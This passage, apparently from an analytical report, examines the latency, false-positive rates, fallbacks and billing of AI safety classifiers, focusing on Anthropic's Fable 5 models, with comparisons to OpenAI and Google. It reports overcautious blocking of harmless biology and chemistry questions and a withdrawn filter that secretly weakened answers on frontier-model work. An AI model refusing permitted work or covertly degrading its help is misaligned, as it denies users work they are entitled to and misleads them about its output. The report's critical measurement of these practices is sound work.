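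The 792 ms figure probably isn't one user's wait either. Liu and colleagues give the time "per input at batch size 8", which suggests that they timed eight prompts together and divided by eight. Multiplying by eight gives 6.3 seconds for GuardReasoner, much closer to the 4.4 seconds that Sai and colleagues found. The same calculation gives about 455 ms for RealGuard instead of 57 ms, which users would notice if the check had to finish first.

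Speed comparisons within a paper are more reliable than absolute times. Liu and colleagues found RealGuard 8B 14 times as fast as GuardReasoner 8B. Sai and colleagues built a similar classifier, CoLaGuard, which always uses six wordless steps, and found it 13 times as fast as their version of GuardReasoner. GuardReasoner's absolute time differs by a factor of more than five between the two papers, but the speedup from wordless reasoning is nearly the same.

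WildGuard took 418 ms on an A100, a data-centre GPU, but only 50 ms on a consumer one. Batching can't explain the difference, which probably comes from how much text WildGuard wrote. It normally writes about 20 tokens to assess the request, the response and whether the model refused, which takes about 400 ms at 20 ms per token. Llorente-Saguer describes a single pass through the classifier, which would be enough to get its score without generating all those tokens.

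Hardware can affect the delay even more. Majhi and colleagues ran one small neural network, Mamba-130M, in 24 ms on an A100 GPU and in about 1,700 ms on an ordinary processor (CPU). They note that calling a shared service in another data centre typically adds 30 to 90 ms of network time, which is as long as many of the classifiers take to run.

Test prompts also tend to be much shorter than real ones. The average request in Anthropic's 2025 sample had about 19,300 tokens. A classifier with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion operations per token, or 310 trillion for a request of that length. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take almost 0.8 seconds to process the request. In a long conversation, a provider can avoid some of this delay by saving the classifier's earlier computations and processing only the new text.

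### The expected delay of a multi-stage filter

The formula for the computing cost of a cascade also gives its average delay, with times in place of computing power. For three stages:

expected delay = t1 + p2 × t2 + p3 × t3

Here t1, t2 and t3 are the times the three stages take, and p2 and p3 are the shares of all traffic that reach the second and third stages.

Majhi and colleagues tested a filter of this kind on attempts to get past a model's safeguards, mixed with harmless prompts. A list of text patterns settled 17.7% of prompts in under a millisecond. The remaining 82.3% went to LightGBM, a set of decision trees that runs on a CPU and took 49.4 ms when tested alone. Only 1.9% went on to Mamba-130M, which took 24.3 ms on a GPU. Ignoring the time for the text patterns, the formula gives:

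0.823 × 49.4 + 0.019 × 24.3 ≈ 41 ms

The paper's version of the formula weights each stage's time by the share of prompts it settles. This gives about 40 ms, but the measured average was 32.8 ms. LightGBM seems to have run faster inside the pipeline, since the same filter without the GPU stage averaged 32.4 ms, which implies about 39 ms for each prompt that reached LightGBM.

On these figures, the filter is slower than simply sending every prompt to the GPU model, which would take 24.3 ms. It does save money. The paper estimates $2.77 per million requests for LightGBM and $6.80 for Mamba. A two-stage cascade reduces the average delay only if the first check takes less time than the second check saves:

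t1 < (1 − e) × t2

where e is the escalation rate. LightGBM fails this test because it takes twice as long as the model it is meant to spare. A simpler CPU classifier in the same paper, a support vector machine, took 3.4 ms and could escalate fewer than 8% of prompts. Followed by Mamba, it would average at most 3.4 + 0.08 × 24.3 ≈ 5.3 ms.

Escalated prompts wait for every stage, so their delay can be far above the average. If a 4 ms probe passed 5.5% of traffic to an 80 ms classifier, the average delay would be 8.4 ms, but a chemist whose questions all triggered the probe would wait 84 ms every time. The average also changes with the traffic. When Majhi and colleagues tested their three-stage filter on attacks from sources it hadn't trained on, 20% of prompts reached the GPU stage and the average rose to 42.8 ms.

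### Agents and fallback models

An agent may call a model hundreds of times in one task, and each call often depends on the result of the last. Over 300 calls in a row, a 4 ms check adds 1.2 seconds, an 80 ms check adds 24 seconds, a 792 ms check adds about four minutes, and a 4.4-second check adds 22 minutes. If each call takes 6.4 seconds without checks, the task takes about 32 minutes. The 80 ms check would lengthen it by only about 1%, but the 4.4-second check would lengthen it by more than half.

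Holding back text until the check finishes delays an agent less than a human reader. A program usually needs the whole of a model's instruction before it can act, so it isn't slowed by receiving the first word late. In the earlier example, the delay is more than a second for a reader but only 80 ms per call for an agent. Letting the text through and cutting it off later is riskier with an agent, which may have deleted a file or sent an email before the verdict arrives. It is safer to let the text stream but hold back each action until the check has finished.

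Fallback adds the time spent on the declined attempt to the second model's own time to first token. Suppose the fallback model also needs 400 ms to start. If a check on the request flags it after 80 ms, the user sees the first word at 480 ms. If a check on the first chunk flags the answer at 1,460 ms, the fallback's first word appears at 1,860 ms. If the first model reasons silently before answering and is flagged after 30 seconds, the second model starts 30 seconds late. The app may also have to resend the request itself, which adds another trip across the network. Because the fallback model can't reuse the first model's internal computations, it may have to read a long conversation from the beginning before answering.

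## How many harmless requests are blocked

In the earlier invented example, one request in 1,000 was harmful and five of every six flags were wrong. If harmful requests are rarer, a filter could block only one in 2,000 harmless requests and still be wrong in 98% of its flags, and a provider could truthfully report either figure.

### How the base rate determines precision

Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests a day and 1,000 of them, or one in 100,000, are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests. It also flags 0.05% of the harmless ones, a figure borrowed from the share of production traffic that Anthropic's latest published weapons classifiers refuse. The filter then flags 950 requests correctly and about 50,000 wrongly, so its precision is about 2%.

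The same filter would look much better or much worse on other traffic:

| Harmful share of traffic | Correct flags a day | Wrong flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95,000 | 49,950 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,500 | 49,995 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 950 | 50,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 95 | 50,000 | 0.19% |

The wrong flags hardly change from row to row, because nearly all the traffic is harmless in every case. The correct flags fall in step with the base rate. With b for the base rate, d for the share of harmful requests that the filter catches and f for the false-positive rate:

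precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, raising the detection rate d from 95% to 100% would raise precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Cutting the false positive rate f from 0.05% to 0.005% would raise precision to 16%. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless requests, which is roughly the base rate of harmful ones.

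At that rate, someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would have one wrongly blocked about once every 100 days, if wrong blocks were spread evenly across users.

A provider can only estimate its base rate, because it can't count the harmful requests that its filter missed. Research papers use test sets with a known share of harmful prompts, but that share is usually far higher than in real traffic. In the jailbreak tests by Majhi and colleagues, 55% of the prompts in the main test set and 97% in another were malicious. On a set that is 55% harmful, the illustrative filter would have a precision above 99.9%.

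### What a published rate counts

A published flag rate includes correct blocks as well as wrong ones, so it is roughly the highest that the false-positive rate could be. In the illustration, the flag rate is 0.051%, almost the same as the false-positive rate. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the same filter would flag 0.145% of requests, and two-thirds of those flags would be correct.

Providers also define false positives differently, sometimes from one document to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes them as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Under this definition, harmless work that Anthropic blocks on purpose as a safety margin does not count as an error. A month earlier, in its post on biology safeguards, Anthropic had counted very low-risk requests inside the safety margin as false positives.

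*Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of that model, claims that the newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives. Further down, it gives 60% as the reduction in all interventions per session, compared with Fable 5, that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can expect. The two figures would match only if correct and incorrect blocks fell by the same proportion.

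Part of the fall came from a rule change that Anthropic made to let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. If, for example, 40 of every 100 earlier blocks had stopped such searches, permitting them would remove those 40 blocks without making the classifier any better at telling harmless work from harmful.

Anthropic has also described its biology figure in two ways. In August, it reported that a retrained classifier had cut all biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. In September, it gave 85% as the reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. These are different groups of requests, and a working biologist's questions may belong only to the first.

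### Requests and sessions

A false-positive rate per request can look negligible and still interrupt many long tasks. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of calls to a model, and an agent makes 200 calls in a session, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^200 ≈ 9.5%

This assumes that each call's chance of being blocked is independent of the others, which is unrealistic. An agent repairing a hospital laboratory's software sends much of the same text with every call, so a phrase that triggers the classifier once will probably trigger it again. The subject also changes little between calls.

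False alarms therefore tend to come in clusters. At 0.05% per call, a 200-call session averages 0.1 false alarms, however they are distributed. If they always came ten at a time, only 1% of sessions would have any, but those sessions would be close to unusable. The share of sessions affected would be highest, at 10%, if no session had more than one, and assuming that false alarms are independent gives a figure close to that maximum.

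When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's new safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. In Anthropic's apps, each trigger caused a fallback to Claude Opus 4.8.

Converting the 5% session figure to a rate per request requires knowing how many requests each session contained. If every session were a single request, 5% of sessions would mean 5% of requests. If every session had 200 requests with independent chances of being flagged, it would mean about 0.026% of requests. The figure also counts every flagged session, including those blocked correctly.

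Han Heloir Yan argues in the blog post *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that an average over sessions suits chat better than agents. Fable 5's lead over older models grows with the length of a task, and so does the number of times a classifier can stop it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 offers some support. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, a safeguard triggered in 20.9% of trials and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. That is more than four times the share of ordinary sessions in which a safeguard triggers, though the subjects of the tasks may explain as much of the gap as their length.

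Anthropic gave a much lower figure for another of Fable 5's filters, which targets work on building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the original system card's estimate that the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That version secretly made the model less effective, and Anthropic withdrew it within 48 hours. Its replacement, which visibly falls back to an Opus model, may well trigger at a different rate. In the revised card, Anthropic says it expects no effect on the vast majority of AI development.

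The 0.03% figure is a share of traffic and the 5% figure is a share of sessions, so they can't be compared directly. If the filter acted on 0.03% of calls at random, it would affect 5.8% of 200-call sessions. The real share of sessions was probably far smaller, because the affected calls came from so few organisations.

### Why biologists and security staff meet most of the blocks

The same two numbers indicate how uneven blocking can be. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the filter would have acted on at least 30% of it. Companies that build language models probably send more than average, which would lower that share, but it would still be far above 0.03%.

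Something similar can happen within the 5%. Suppose, again as an invented example, that 3% of sessions concern biology or chemistry, and that 90% of those fall back, along with 2% of all other sessions. The total is 4.6%, which is under 5%, but a biologist would rarely get an answer from the model she chose. The 90% is plausible because Anthropic stated at launch that Fable 5 would fall back for most biology and chemistry requests.

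Outside evaluators ran into the blocks when they tried to test Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects the block rates they reported. Terminal-Bench is included here for comparison.

| Test of Fable 5 | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
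| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard academic questions | 9% of questions |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line coding | 20.9% of trials |
| Agents' Last Exam, long agentic tasks | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Ordinary users would not see these rates, because evaluators choose difficult material, much of it scientific. The table is more useful for showing how much the rate depends on subject. In tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent company, most of the fallbacks were on science questions.

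Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed the overall index, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. The difference on GPQA Diamond consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the safeguards must have blocked at least 37.6% of the set.

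The later updates lowered the average block rate but changed little for many specialists. After the August change, Anthropic still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. After the September change, it still redirected requests about penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission. The updates helped patients asking about blood tests a great deal, but virologists may have noticed little difference. There are fewer blocks now than at launch, but a larger share of them probably affects professionals.

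### An independent test on exam questions

The unsigned report *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* (2026) gives results by subject. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. A script sent each question separately through Claude Code and asked for only the letter of the answer. As a control, the script sent the same questions to Opus 4.8 in the same way.

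Opus 4.8 answered all 120 requests. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43, or 36%. The last column below gives a 95% confidence interval for each rate, treating the 15 questions as if they were a random sample.

| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 78–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45–92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32–84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27–79% |
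| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |

The blocked questions included ones about natural selection among giraffes, how muscles recover after hard exercise, and which senses rely on chemistry.

The test is good evidence that, at the time, Fable 5 blocked a large share of ordinary biology and chemistry coursework. Every question was harmless, the script recorded blocks mechanically, and the control rules out the questions and the script as the cause. The result also matches Anthropic's own account of a filter that covered most biology and chemistry.

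The evidence for the report's more striking claims is weaker. The report emphasises that the safeguards blocked high-school biology questions more often than virology questions (15 of 15 against 11 of 15). If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in ten. The overall block rate of 36% depends on which subjects were tested, since all the blocks fell in four of the eight. A test with only one biology subject would have given a much lower rate.

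The test also used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random selection, and the author ran it through only one product. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, Claude Code normally passed flagged prompts to Opus 4.8. The script received hard errors instead, so it may not have reproduced what a person using Claude Code would see. The results also predate the retrained biology classifier, so they shouldn't be used to estimate how Fable 5 behaves now.

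The 0% block rate for computer security is far below Vals AI's nearly 100% for cybersecurity, probably because the two tests contain different kinds of requests. MMLU's questions cover what a term means or which statement about a protocol is true, while a practical security test may involve finding or exploiting a flaw. Two block rates aren't necessarily comparable just because they share a category name such as "cybersecurity".

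### Guard models at a low false-positive rate

Developers who don't have a provider's own classifiers can run a guard model, a ready-made safety classifier such as ShieldGemma or Llama Guard. Researchers often rate guard models by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect classifier 1.

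Llorente-Saguer also measured how many harmful prompts each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag only 1% of harmless ones. The harmless prompts included 250 from XSTest, a 2024 benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The probe figures below are averages over 12 small models.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives |
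|---|---|---|
| Probe tuned to rank harmful prompts higher | 0.982 | 80% |
| Probe from the difference between average activations | 0.975 | 71% |
| Probe based on the angle between activations | 0.962 | 61% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 0.94 | 30% |

ShieldGemma's AUROC is only slightly lower than the probes', but at a 1% false positive rate it misses 70% of harmful prompts, compared with 20% for the best probe.

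AUROC doesn't show this because it gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%. Most of those rates are unusable in practice, since no provider could run a chat service that blocked 40% of harmless requests. Rates below 1% cover a hundredth of the curve's width, so they add at most 0.01 to the area under it. A classifier could catch no harmful requests in that range and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

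Llorente-Saguer took a probe fitted to the base version of a Gemma 3 model and applied it to the version trained to follow instructions. Its AUROC was 0.922, only 0.057 below that of a probe fitted directly to the instruction-trained version, but its detection rate at 1% false positives was 17.5%, compared with 75.1% for the directly fitted probe.

Even with false positives limited to 1%, the illustrative provider would wrongly flag a million requests a day, 20 times as many as at 0.05%. A stricter limit cannot raise detection, so ShieldGemma would catch at most 30% of these prompts at 0.05%.

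A classifier can also have a high F1 score, which combines precision and detection in one number, and still flag many harmless prompts. Majhi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.96 for Mamba-130M on a test set with 55% malicious prompts. If precision and detection were both 96%, the classifier would have flagged about 4.9% of the harmless prompts. At the illustrative provider, the same rate would produce almost five million wrong flags a day.

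Low false-positive rates are hard to measure with small test sets. A filter that wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, or one in 2,000, would most likely flag none of the 250 prompts from XSTest if they were typical of its traffic. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, a tester would need to run about 6,000 representative harmless prompts without a false positive.

### Over-refusal benchmarks and samples of real traffic

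Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. Benchmarks such as XSTest measure it with harmless prompts that a crude filter would block. They are useful for comparing systems, but because the prompts are deliberately difficult, the percentage refused is not the share of real users who would be refused.

Anthropic tests for this with its own set of sensitive but harmless requests, which covers 16 policy areas and seven languages. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them through the API and about fifty times as many, 0.49%, with the Claude app's system prompt. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.40% and 0.91%, respectively.

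Those results are hard to reconcile with Fable 5 falling back to Opus 4.8 on most biology questions. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its classifiers and fallback switched on, yet its rate of 0.01% was no higher than the 0.03% for Mythos 5, the same underlying model without these safeguards. Perhaps few of the prompts touched on biology, or perhaps an answer from Opus 4.8 didn't count as a block. Either way, the benchmark can't have captured the blocks that Fable 5's users met most often.

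The benchmark also uses single questions, but a request that looks harmless alone may look suspicious after an hour of work on a company's login system.

Real traffic avoids some of these problems. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive, with tasks such as patching known flaws and responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1 blocked far less of this work than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5.

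If the language model misclassifies a disguised attack as defence, this design counts a correct block as a false positive. The sample may also leave out some of the people worst affected, because security engineers who kept getting blocked on the older models may have taken their work elsewhere.

A false-positive rate is also hard to interpret without the detection rate. Sonnet 5 blocked defensive work less often than Fable 5.1, but in another of Anthropic's tests it failed to stop some requests to find flaws in compiled programs, which Anthropic wants its safeguards to catch.

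## What happens after a flag and who pays for a wrong one

What a false positive costs the user depends on what the provider does next. Suppose a pharmacology student asks a hosted model how a plant toxin enters human cells, a topic in her textbook, and a biology classifier flags the question. The provider could respond in any of these ways:

| Provider's response | What the student sees | What she loses |
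|---|---|---|
| Refuse before any output | A notice, or an empty response through the API | The whole answer |
| Stop partway | The opening of an answer | The rest, and perhaps the price of the opening |
| Answer in a limited way | A general account without the details | The details |
| Switch to a less capable model | A complete answer and a notice | Some quality and some time |
| Weaken the answer silently | What looks like a normal answer | Some quality, and any chance of noticing |

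A student with a textbook question loses little by being switched to a less capable model, which will probably give much the same answer. A drug designer who chose the strongest model because weaker ones had failed loses most of what she was paying for. Stopping an agent partway through a task can be worse than refusing at the start, because it may leave a program half rewritten.

Limited answers usually come from the model's own training. Since GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI has trained its models to give "safe completions", which answer as much of a question as they safely can. When its classifiers withhold an answer, OpenAI suggests that the user ask how to prevent or fix a security problem and leave out exploit details that the task doesn't need.

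Anthropic mostly switches models. Because each wrong flag then does less harm, it can afford a stricter threshold.

### From a refusal to a second model

When a classifier blocks a request on Anthropic's API, the refusal message usually gives one of five categories: cybersecurity, biology, frontier-model development, reasoning extraction or general harms. Frontier-model development covers work that could help someone build a competing AI model. Reasoning extraction means getting the model to write out its internal reasoning, which a rival could use as training data. Harmless software can trigger that category, for example by asking for output with a field called "reasoning". Ordinary error monitoring misses refusals because the server returns them as successful responses, and Anthropic advises developers to count them separately.

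A flagged API request is refused, and nothing more happens unless the developer has asked for fallback to a second model. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that no setting covers a whole account. Every call must ask for fallback, including calls by subagents, the helpers that an agent gives parts of its task. Since July 2026, developers have been able to let Anthropic choose the second model based on the category of the flag. They can also name up to three models themselves. The reasoning extraction category has no recommended second model, so those refusals stand.

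After a flag, Anthropic's apps automatically switch to another model and notify the user. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's product page for the model it released in November 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.8 as the usual fallback for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology. If users turn switching off, a flag pauses the conversation instead, and they can edit the message.

If the flag comes partway through a streamed answer, the second model receives the text so far and continues from there. If the developer asked for the answer in one piece, the API drops the partial text and the second model answers from the beginning, but the customer still pays for what the first model wrote. If the second model is overloaded, the customer gets the original refusal.

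Switching models in a long conversation would be expensive without a further arrangement. An app normally sends the whole conversation with every new message, and Anthropic can store the model's computations for the earlier text in a prompt cache so that the model doesn't have to repeat them. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, writing text to a five-minute cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, while reading it back costs at most a tenth of the ordinary price. But each model needs its own cache, so the second model would have to write the entire conversation to a new one.

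Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund for retrying a refused request on a second model. Anthropic bills the retry as though the conversation had been on the second model from the start, so the developer pays the lower price of a cache read instead of a cache write. Anthropic's own fallback tools apply the credit automatically. Developers who write their own retry receive a token with the refusal and must return it within five minutes, with the prompt unchanged. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes the same manual procedure for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud. The credit does not apply to Claude Haiku 5.5 or batch jobs.

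For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends later messages in that conversation straight to the model that answered, as long as the developer keeps fallback switched on. This spares the customer the delay, and sometimes the charge, of another attempt that would probably fail. But one wrong flag can also move an hour of work to a less capable model.

App users have a similar problem, because the app stays on the second model for the rest of the conversation unless they switch back. The flagged text is still in the conversation, so switching back may trigger the classifier again. The user may not have written that text. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers also read files, search results and the app's memory of earlier chats.

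### Which blocks Anthropic charges for

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record two changes to billing for refused requests. On 2 June 2026, a week before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic stopped charging API customers for requests that it refused before any output. On 24 September, it started charging again for such requests if they were refused under the biology, frontier-model development or reasoning extraction categories. Requests blocked before any output for cybersecurity or general harms remain free. If the model has already begun to answer, the customer pays for the input and the text written so far, whatever the category.

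Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. When blocks are free, an attacker can try thousands of variations and pay only for the ones that succeed. But the charge may not be much of an obstacle. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, 10,000 blocked requests of 2,000 tokens each would cost $160. Anthropic has offered up to $35,000 for a single successful attack, and people with that much at stake would hardly notice a $160 bill. With 100,000 tokens per request, the bill would be $8,000, which might matter to someone running many such campaigns. Blocked requests, even free ones, also slow an attacker down because they count towards the customer's rate limit, the cap on how fast it can use the API.

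The charges also affect Anthropic's incentives. If it blocks a harmless request for free, it loses a sale and may already have used computing power on the request. Charging for the block recovers some of the loss, which gives Anthropic less financial reason to correct the mistake. Anthropic limits this problem by charging only in categories where it measures few false positives, and it says the list may change. But it does the measuring itself and gives no figures with the rule.

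Anthropic also words the rule in two ways, referring to low "volumes" of false positives for developers and the lowest "rates" for app users. Biology could easily have a low volume of false positives but a high rate among biologists, because few customers ask about biology. Anthropic's September definition of a false positive also leaves out the safety margin, so a virologist could pay for many blocked questions that are never counted.

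She has a reason to send such questions straight to Opus 5 or to apply for verified access. A security engineer has less reason to avoid Fable, because a cybersecurity block before any output is free and only takes time. Keeping those blocks free makes sense, because programmers would otherwise pay for the extra false alarms from the classifier Anthropic added after the Amazon report.

Charging for partial answers is easier to justify, because the model has already generated that text. But a wrong flag then costs the customer more the later it comes, and the customer can't control the timing.

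### What one fallback costs

Suppose a conversation of 200,000 tokens is in Fable 5.2's cache. The user adds a message of 1,000 tokens, and the answer is 2,000 tokens long. Anthropic charges the following prices per million tokens, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are identical:

| | Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $8.00 | $5.00 |
| Output | $40.00 | $25.00 |
| Reading from the cache | $0.20 | $0.50 |

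Without a flag, Fable 5.2 costs 12.8 cents: 4 cents for reading the conversation, 0.8 cents for the new message and 8 cents for the answer. The table below compares this with several kinds of fallback. It assumes that the credit works for Fable 5.2 as it does for Fable 5.1, and it excludes the cost of adding the new message and answer to the cache.

| What happens | Charge for Fable 5.2 | Charge for Opus | Total |
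|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 12.8¢ | – | 12.8¢ |
| Cybersecurity flag before any output | 0¢ | 15.5¢ | 15.5¢ |
| Biology flag before any output | 4.8¢ | 15.5¢ | 20.3¢ |
| Flag halfway through a streamed answer | 8.8¢ | 13.5¢ | 22.3¢ |
| Biology flag before any output, without the credit | 4.8¢ | 130.5¢ | 135.3¢ |

The credit saves $1.15, far more than the charge for the block itself. Without the credit, Opus would have to write 200,000 tokens to its cache at $6.25 per million.

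Even with the credit and a free block, Opus, the less capable model, costs more here than Fable 5.2 would have. Its prices for new input and output are lower, but reading the cache costs two and a half times as much. With messages and answers of this length, Opus costs more once the conversation exceeds about 110,000 tokens. If the conversation stays with Opus, the customer keeps paying the difference on later turns.

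The credit doesn't help when the flag comes at the start of a conversation. Suppose a researcher opens with 200,000 tokens of biology papers, and the classifier blocks the request before any output. Nothing is in the cache yet, so she pays the full input price of $1.60 and gets no answer. She then pays another $1.00 for Opus 5 to process the same papers. If a cybersecurity classifier had blocked the request, she would have paid only the $1.00 for Opus 5.

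Subscribers to Anthropic's apps don't usually pay per token. On the more expensive plans, Anthropic deducts use of Fable from a weekly allowance, and on cheaper plans it requires separate usage credits. A blocked request that Anthropic charges for presumably uses up some of the allowance or credits.

### The dispute over Fable 5's hidden limits

When Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, users could see its fallbacks for biology and cybersecurity, but not its filter for frontier-model development. When that filter flagged a request, the model could give a deliberately weaker answer without notifying the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card.

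*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports criticism of the limits. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, argued that "secret sabotage" strengthened the case of people who see AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would increase its power over everyone else by still using its best model for its own frontier research while holding back theirs.

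Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologised. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes its explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said it had wanted to release the model quickly, and a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can test what triggers it, so it has to be robust. An invisible one can have a narrower target, with very few false positives. Anthropic called its choice of an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for biology and cybersecurity.

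Anthropic had a point that a visible block shows attackers immediately that an attempt has failed, while a weakened answer leaves them guessing. But a weakened answer also leaves a wrongly flagged user guessing. She doesn't know that anything has happened, so she can't appeal, rephrase the question or try another model. If she is testing a new training method and the model's help is poor, she may conclude that the method doesn't work.

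Anthropic estimated that the filter would affect 0.03% of traffic, but that figure also left out the doubt the filter created among other users. Anyone who got a bad answer about machine learning could wonder whether Fable 5 had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened it. A low false-positive rate doesn't remove that doubt, because users can't tell which answers are affected.

In the rest of its statement, reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic warned that making the filter visible would mean more false positives for users while it improved the classifiers. The increase may not have lasted, since by September Anthropic measured few false positives in this category. Anthropic also now charges for this category, so testing the visible filter at least costs money.

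The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's complaint. Willison welcomed it but said dropping the restriction altogether would have been much better. Anthropic has kept the restriction. Its developer documentation attributes the restriction to commercial terms that limit the use of Claude to develop competing models, which makes it harder to defend as purely a safety measure.

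### How OpenAI and Google handle flagged requests

OpenAI faced complaints about switching models without telling users before Anthropic did. In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT was sending some emotional or sensitive messages to a different model, and they couldn't turn the switching off. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, according to Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities*.

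In February 2026, a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed that it had suddenly become slower and checked its logs. He reported in the forum thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) that the older GPT-5.2 was answering instead of the model he had chosen, and he suspected that a cybersecurity safeguard was the cause. By late April, Codex displayed a notice when it sent a suspicious request to GPT-5.2, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026).

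With GPT-5.6, OpenAI relied more on pausing suspicious answers for a second check. In June 2026, OpenAI explained that Codex might give waiting users the choice to retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. Someone who had recently sent many risky-looking requests could face the extra check on every request, including those unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. A later version of OpenAI's help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, still describes the delay but no longer mentions the faster model.

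A wrong flag on OpenAI's API can affect much more than one answer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that an entire organisation can temporarily lose access to the models concerned if suspicious activity passes a set level and the developer hasn't given each of its users an identifier. With identifiers, OpenAI can act against one person instead. The suspension usually lasts seven days, but customers can appeal to regain access sooner.

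A mistaken biology flag could have more lasting consequences. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI may block an identifier completely when it is highly confident of a violation, and it can't currently unblock one. OpenAI also asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. A researcher blocked by mistake could therefore lose access through that developer's product indefinitely. None of these guides explains who pays for a blocked request.

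On Google's developer forum, one customer complained that *Gemini 3.1 Pro charges tokens for safety-rejected requests*. The customer said that with Gemini 3 Pro, Google blocked unsafe prompts before the model ran and didn't charge for them. Gemini 3.1 Pro reportedly received a hidden safety instruction, reasoned about the request and wrote a refusal, and Google charged for all of it, including the hidden instruction. A single complaint about a model Google has since superseded is weak evidence of what Google does now.

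The complaint illustrates how the type of refusal can determine who pays. A model that writes its own refusal uses tokens, and a provider that charges by the token will bill for them unless it makes an exception. The developer also complained that nothing in the response marked it as a safety refusal. Without such a marker, developers can't easily program their software to retry refused requests on another model.

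## The cost of human review

A three-minute human review of a flagged conversation costs the provider roughly a dollar or two, far more than running a classifier on it. Providers therefore use human reviewers mainly for cases that automated checks can't resolve and cases where a mistake would be serious.

### Which cases reach a person

A live answer can't wait for human review. The 300-token answer in the earlier example takes about six seconds, while a reviewer might need three minutes even if available immediately. The illustrative provider with 100 million requests a day gets about 51,000 flags a day, or one every 1.7 seconds. An automated system therefore decides whether to block each answer. A person who reads the case later can't change what the user has already seen, but can close or restore the account, report a crime or help correct the classifier.

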